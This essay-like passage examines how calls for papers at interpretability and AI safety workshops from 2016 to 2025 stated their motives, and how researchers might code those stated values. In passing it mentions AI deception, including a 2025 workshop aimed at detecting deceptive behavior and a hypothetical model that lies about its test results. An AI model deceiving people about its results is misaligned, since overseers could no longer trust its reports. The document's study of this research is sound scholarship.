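| Dangers from misaligned or more advanced systems | 2016 on a loose reading, 2017 on a strict one | 2025 |
| Deception or resistance to oversight, including topics | 2019 | 2025 |
| Deception or resistance to oversight, as a stated reason | None | 2025 |
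| Catastrophe for society | 2022 | None |

The word search performs worst because it picks out 2019 for a mention of robots that fail badly in training, and misses the 2022 announcement on LessWrong, which used the terms "x-risk" and "existential risks". A search for "existential" produces a misleading match in 2016, where the word appears in a sponsor's name.

"None" in the table means only that no such call has turned up. It is most reliable for the mechanistic interpretability series, because the rationales for all three editions survive. The entries for 2020 to 2023 are the least reliable, and finding a single lost abstract from those years could change the dates in the right-hand column.

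### No steady climb

The calls moved from self-driving cars in 2016 to deceptive AI in 2025, but their language about catastrophic risk did not grow steadily more explicit, even though AI systems improved enormously over those years. The call for the August 2017 reliability workshop was milder than its predecessor eight months earlier. Warnings about advanced systems were clearer in the call for the 2019 safety workshop than in the call for the 2024 mechanistic interpretability workshop, although models had become far more capable by then. The most explicit text dates from 2022.

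Part of the confusion comes from treating two kinds of workshop as one series. Safety organizers have to explain what could go wrong because their subject is preventing it, while interpretability organizers can appeal to scientific curiosity or to developers who want better models. A fair comparison would therefore track each kind separately, but even then the safety workshops' scores don't rise steadily. A score of 4 in 2022 was followed by scores of 1 and 2 in 2025, although different people organized the later workshops.

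The levels also appeared out of order. Organizers at NeurIPS named existential risk three years before organizers at any of these conferences are known to have given deception as a reason for a workshop. People may believe that AI could destroy humanity through misuse or an arms race, even if it never deceived anyone. A researcher may also want to catch a model that lies about its test results without believing that AI threatens humanity's survival.

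The best evidence for a rise in catastrophic-risk language comes from the mechanistic interpretability series. Five of the seven organizers of the 2024 workshop returned for 2025, so a change of organizers doesn't fully explain the move from level 1 to level 3. But the move depends on a single clause in a rationale that is otherwise about science, and the surviving rationales of the other 2025 interpretability workshops contain no similar clause. On December 7, 2025, NeurIPS held both the mechanistic interpretability workshop, whose organizers wanted to detect deceptive behavior, and CogInterp, whose organizers wanted to know how models think and mentioned no danger.

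## Do the stated reasons show why the research was done?

The CogInterp organizers mentioned no danger in their 2025 call, but they may still have worried about deceptive AI. How much this omission means depends on whether organizers use a call for papers to describe what people in their field care about, which they are in a position to know, or to give whatever reasons are most likely to get the workshop accepted by the conference and attract papers.

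Whether calls are reports or advertisements matters most for the mechanistic interpretability workshops, whose organizers wrote about "undesirable behavior" in 2024 and "deceptive behavior" in 2025. If calls are reports, researchers had become more worried about deception, but if they are advertisements, researchers may have been just as worried in 2024 and the organizers only changed what they chose to say in public.

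### What organizers said elsewhere

An organizer who gives different reasons to different audiences is probably tailoring them. Neel Nanda, one of the seven organizers of the 2024 workshop, announced it on the Alignment Forum and called it a "lagging indicator" of the field "gaining legitimacy as an academic field". He also hoped it would help with field building, which means recruiting people and introducing them to each other.

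In the public call on the ICML workshop's site, the organizers wrote instead that people in industry and academia worked in "relatively disparate circles", with slightly different notation and terminology. They said they wanted to bring the two groups together. This is also field building, worded in a way that neither group would object to. The announcement doesn't reveal a hidden safety motive either. Nanda didn't mention safety in it, perhaps because readers of an alignment forum don't need to be told why it matters.

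When the organizers of the 2025 vision workshop applied for money on Manifund, Nanda offered a small amount for extras such as dinners, saying he considered mechanistic interpretability "an impactful field of safety". He also told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that researchers were starting to see real examples of the dangers they had expected from AGI, and that he wanted interpretability to show whether people should be concerned. But he gave no safety reason in the July 2025 email for the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which he signed on behalf of the organizing committee. He seems to have been more open about safety when he spoke only for himself.

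The vision workshop's organizers also gave more reasons in their application than on their site. Much of the application reads like a proposal to CVPR, which hosted the workshop, since it compares the workshop with others there and includes an ethics statement. The organizers argued that vision models were entering healthcare, driving and security, and that people had to understand the models' decisions in order to remove bias, harmful content and hallucinations. They thought interpretability would let people "audit models for unsafe behavior". They also suggested that vision had fewer interpretability researchers than language because language research had traditionally been closer to safety.

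The overview on the MIV workshop's site begins with the same two sentences as the application, but it makes only the scientific case and omits the hospitals and cars. The organizers repeated their topic list almost word for word in the workshop's call for papers. Safety appears in the list once, in a question about editing models to make them "more safe, less biased". The application would score 1 on the explicitness scale, and the overview would score 0.

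One would expect this of an advertisement. In CVPR's *Call for Workshop Proposals*, the workshop chairs asked for topics that the main conference would not fully explore and for discussion of "technical, application, and community issues". The organizers' remarks about the neglect of vision and about hospitals fit that request well. A more innocent explanation is that the overview is short and vision researchers already know why a car must recognize pedestrians. The scientific interest, at least, appears to have been real, because it lasted. The organizers of the 2026 follow-up, the HOW workshop, widened the subject to a "broader scientific study" of how vision models learn and reason.

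Safety was also mentioned more explicitly at a smaller meeting in 2024, the New England Mechanistic Interpretability (NEMI) workshop. Max Tegmark, another organizer of that year's ICML workshop, moderated a panel there on how the field "can help keep AI safe and beneficial", which was more direct than anything the ICML organizers had written. But the panel took half an hour of a full day, and most of the posters and talks were about science, such as whether all the features in a language model are linear. A panel topic is also weaker evidence than a stated reason, since a moderator can ask how interpretability helps safety without thinking safety is the field's purpose.

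Sponsors can also have their own purposes. CSER, the Cambridge center that co-sponsored the reliability workshop in December 2016, valued such workshops because they "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers a place to publish. The organizers wrote in the NIPS abstract that they wanted to strengthen "the field of reliability engineering". That phrase may have been a tactful name for AI safety, but it also accurately describes work on self-driving cars that meet unfamiliar conditions.

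In one case the public and private accounts agree. The organizers of the 2019 workshop on safe machine learning openly stated their interest in long-term safety in the call for papers, ICLR's *SafeML2019*, and Krakovna reported the same interest afterwards. People who submit to a safety workshop expect to read about safety, so the organizers had little reason to play down that interest.

### The same people in both kinds of workshop

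People had moved between safety and interpretability workshops for years before the 2025 calls, so the supporters of safety were not newcomers. This suggests that safety was not added to the calls because it was fashionable.

In 2016, some safety researchers already wanted to look inside AI systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, held a series of talks and workshops called the *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, which ended just before ICML that June. The first week was about transparency. The organizers warned that an AI system's internal states and reasoning may be too hard for people to understand, which makes it harder to anticipate what the system will do and to correct errors.

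Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI then helped Jacob Steinhardt, Adrian Weller and others organize the first reliability workshop at ICML. Colleagues of the reliability organizers were already making a safety argument for interpretability, but neither Steinhardt's emailed call for papers nor the WHI entry in the ICML program contains one.

Weller co-organized two reliability workshops in 2016 and later worked on WHI, where he and his colleagues gave no safety reason in the 2020 program entry. Steinhardt helped organize the 2019 debugging workshop at ICLR. The workshop's site listed him at OpenAI and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of work on AI risk, but the abstract he wrote with Adebayo and colleagues discussed bail and loans. Been Kim co-organized WHI in 2016 and 2020 and gave a keynote at the 2025 mechanistic interpretability workshop, whose organizers did mention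 deception.

This overlap supports reading the 2025 call as a report, because its organizers named a concern that people close to these workshops had held for at least nine years. But a call can report a concern long after people first hold it, so anyone who used the calls to date this concern would have been wrong by most of a decade.

The overlap is weak evidence of any one organizer's reasons, because calls usually have several authors. The debugging abstract had six, including Rich Caruana, who had spent years on medical models. Perhaps they used only the reasons all six accepted, or perhaps one wrote the draft and the others didn't object. Steinhardt may have cared about advanced AI, parole decisions, or both.

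The organizers of the debugging workshop gave selectors and attendees the same main reason, as they would have if they believed it. Their program entry seems to have been written for selectors, since it has a section on the target audience predicting that the panel would "generate a lot of excitement and debate". On their site they cut this section and the comparison with software engineering, but kept the sentences about employment, bail, parole and lending.

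### Old sentences in new calls

Reused text makes it even harder to tell when people's motives changed. In 2020, for example, the WHI organizers described researchers as "now also starting" to build interpretable models with recent advances, as they had in 2016.

Light rewording is harder to notice. In June 2016 the reliability organizers asked how people can be "confident" that a system that did well in the past will do well in the future. That December they asked when such a system will continue to do well, and in the 2017 abstract they asked when people can "trust" that it will. The question hardly changed, but someone searching for "trust" would find only the last version and could conclude that trust became a concern in 2017.

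Three calls with the same opening shouldn't count as three independent signs of what the field cared about. A rewritten passage is better evidence, because somebody had to decide what to put in it. The mechanistic interpretability organizers, for example, replaced their rationale in 2025.

### Lipton's complaint about motives

All this assumes that researchers had definite reasons that a call could report or conceal. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a paper at the first WHI workshop, Lipton (2016) doubted that many did. He complained that few researchers said what interpretability is or why it matters, and that many treated its value as an axiom. The motives he found were "diverse and occasionally discordant".

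Lipton began by arguing that people ask for explanations because a model's predictions aren't enough for them, which implies that the model's training objective differs from what they really want. An employer, for example, wants hiring software to be productive, ethical and legal, but developers can't easily turn ethics into a number for the software to maximize. Interpretability is supposed to help with goals like this.

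He then sorted the motives into four groups:

- Trust, which may mean confidence in a model's accuracy, a feeling of ease, or confidence that the model will behave well in real conditions.
- Causality, where researchers look for hypotheses about the world that they can test by experiment.
- Transferability, or whether a model will still work when conditions change, as they would have for the asthmatics with pneumonia.
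- Informativeness, where a model helps a person decide, for instance by pointing a doctor to similar past cases.

Lipton argued that if trust only means confidence in accuracy, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy without any explanation. The other motives can conflict. Using a simpler model to win doctors' trust now may slow later improvements in healthcare if a black box would have predicted better. Trying to satisfy people's wish for an explanation may produce one that is plausible but misleading. Lipton compared this to admissions officers who attribute a decision to an applicant's "leadership" when the real reason is race or gender.

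He supported his complaint with examples and didn't count how many papers lacked a reason. Still, the complaint suggests why calls seem to have a clearer purpose than the research they invite. Conferences ask organizers to explain why their subject matters, while a paper on a new explanation method can just cite earlier papers on the same problem.

### Who hears the explanation and who gains

A year later at WHI, Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, distinguished the audience for an explanation from the person who benefits. He listed eight purposes for transparency. A developer may want to debug a system, a user may want to predict what it will do or challenge a decision, and an expert may need to trace what went wrong after a crash. Society may want to overcome a reasonable fear of the unknown, and testers may want to check a system against safety standards. Weller thought these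 six purposes were broadly good for society if the explanations are faithful.

In the remaining two, the company that deploys the system benefits. It may explain a prediction so that people feel comfortable and keep using the system, or explain a recommendation so that they buy the product. Weller cited a 1970s experiment to show how little such an explanation needs to contain. Researchers tried to jump the line at a library copy machine, and 60% of people let them in when they gave no reason, 94% when they said they were in a rush, and 93% when they said only that they had to make copies, which is no reason to jump the line.

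Weller helped edit the proceedings of that WHI workshop. Its program entry included the complaint that black boxes offer "little comfort" to decision makers, and giving comfort is close to the purpose Weller trusted least. He also warned against confusing means with goals. He wrote that if a self-driving car passes strict tests and hardly ever crashes, it may make sense to use it without fully understanding it.

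His distinction also applies to calls. A call is written for selectors and possible submitters, and its organizers benefit if it succeeds. The copy-machine result is a reason to be cautious about stock phrases such as "high-stakes applications", since a familiar reason may satisfy a busy reviewer even if it explains nothing.

### Two communities with one label

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) comes closest to directly explaining why people took up this research. It distinguishes four uses of the word "mechanistic". The strictest refers to research that finds the causal steps inside a network between input and output. A looser use covers any study of a network's internals. A third refers to work by members of a particular community, whatever their methods or goals. Some people now use the word for all interpretability research.

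According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" at OpenAI in 2020 to distinguish his work on image networks from maps of important pixels, which many researchers had come to distrust. The new community then turned to language models, which the BlackboxNLP researchers had been studying for years with similar methods. Many of the newcomers had no background in language research or even machine learning. They had often come because of arguments that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding the models more deeply could reduce it.

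Until mid-2023, alignment researchers mostly shared their interpretability work on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community opposed publishing it at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. BlackboxNLP researchers often didn't know this work existed, and some who found out complained that the newcomers were reinventing old methods.

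If this history is right, fear of catastrophe was driving many people's research well before any known interpretability call mentioned deception. The 2024 organizers, who wanted to attract academics as well as this community, left it out. This is the strongest evidence that organizers tailored the calls to their audience. However, Saphra and Wiegreffe relied on publications, social media posts and their own knowledge of the field rather than a survey of people's motives, and Saphra was on the 2024 workshop's panel. They also credit both communities with intellectual curiosity and a sense of social responsibility.

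Their account of the label suggests that people at a workshop may not share its organizers' reasons. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, had given out millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability, and students were keen to work on it, so established language researchers began to call their own work mechanistic. Someone who studied singular and plural subjects in 2018 could submit similar research to a mechanistic interpretability workshop in 2024 without having become more worried about AI.

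The two communities have since become more open about safety together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is subtitled "The State of Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety", and its authors include Saphra and two of the 2024 organizers, Fazl Barez and Mor Geva.

### A way to measure stated reasons

Anecdotes like these can't show how common each motive was. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, developed a more systematic method for research papers. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, sentence by sentence. They began with a short list of ethical principles and user rights, discussed ten papers until they agreed completely, and added new values as they found them. They labeled more than 3,500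 sentences in all.

They also rated how well each paper connected its project to a need in society:

| Connection to a societal need | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 68% |
| Stated but not justified | 17% |
| Stated and somewhat justified | 11% |
| Stated and rigorously justified | 4% |

Performance was a value in 96% of the 100 papers, generalization in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Only two papers mentioned that the work might have negative effects. The sample was famous papers from all of machine learning, so these figures don't show how interpretability researchers would score.

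Birhane and colleagues pointed out that researchers write conference papers to win the approval of reviewers, and concluded that the papers, sincere or not, reveal what authors believe their community values. Similarly, a call for papers that is more an advertisement than a report of the organizers' reasons still contains information about the people it is meant to attract. If organizers thought in 2025 that mentioning deception would help their workshop, or at least not hurt it, that is evidence about the field even if none of them cared about deception.

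A reason that could put people off, or that organizers back with money or effort, is better evidence of their own views than one that everybody likes. For example, the organizers of the 2022 ML Safety Workshop set aside $50,000 in prizes for analyses of existential risk, so they probably thought the subject was important.

Later researchers have automated this kind of coding. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, labeled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values, then used word lists to classify 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They found that AI researchers mentioned seven of the values more often over time. They suggest that researchers had learned to state their values more clearly, though the increase could also mean that researchers' priorities had changed. Birhane and colleagues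 had also tried automatic methods, and found that these methods favored values that are easy to spot and missed subtle ones.

### Two passages, two coders

Two passages show where coders of calls might disagree. In the 2024 mechanistic interpretability call, the organizers wrote that people know little about how models achieve their "many impressive capabilities", which makes it hard to rely on them when the stakes are high or to deal with undesirable behavior. In the 2019 debugging abstract, Adebayo and colleagues wrote that models are "often very scalable" and increasingly used for decisions about jobs, bail, parole and loans, but that developers need to find and correct systematic mistakes before deployment.

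Suppose coders A and B rate both passages on Birhane and colleagues' scale and check them for four of Jiang and colleagues' values.

| Judgment | 2024, coder A | 2024, coder B | 2019, coder A | 2019, coder B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal need | Stated | Not mentioned | Somewhat justified | Stated |
| Understanding | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Performance | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Efficiency | No | No | Yes | No |
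| Fairness and ethics | No | No | Yes | No |

Both coders' readings are defensible. A thinks "impressive" praises performance, while B thinks the organizers used the word only to introduce a worry. A counts "scalable" as a mention of efficiency, which is how *Research Borderlands* (2025), a study of writing in different research communities, defines it. B reads it as a concession before a complaint. A thinks a passage about systematic mistakes in bail decisions is obviously about fairness, but B wants a word such as "discrimination", which comes only later in the abstract.

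The coders agree on five of the eight yes-or-no judgments, or 62.5%. Some of that is luck. Researchers correct for luck with a measure called kappa:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder says yes. A says yes five times out of eight and B twice, so *p*ₑ is (5/8 × 2/8) + (3/8 × 6/8), or about 0.44. Kappa is then 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Birhane and colleagues report 87% agreement among annotators labeling sentences, but only 0.45 on a version of kappa, which they call moderate. Most values are absent from most sentences, so two people will often agree just by saying no.

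A's and B's ratings of societal need differ by one step for both passages, but A and B each rate the 2019 passage higher. Rankings may therefore be more reliable than individual labels. Birhane and colleagues also found substantial agreement on which values were most common.

To test whether calls report why the research was done or merely advertise it, researchers could collect proposals, calls, emails and forum posts by the same organizers, remove the names and dates, and have several people code them. If the reasons changed with the audience, that would be evidence of advertising. If the accepted papers' introductions gave the same reasons as the call, that would be evidence of reporting, though some authors might have copied the call to please its reviewers. Jiang and colleagues plan to compare stated values with funding sources, which could show whether researchers' reasons vary with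 their funding. But coders can only label what somebody wrote down. Coding every workshop entry in ICML's 2016 program, for example, would not have revealed that MIRI had just spent a week on transparency.
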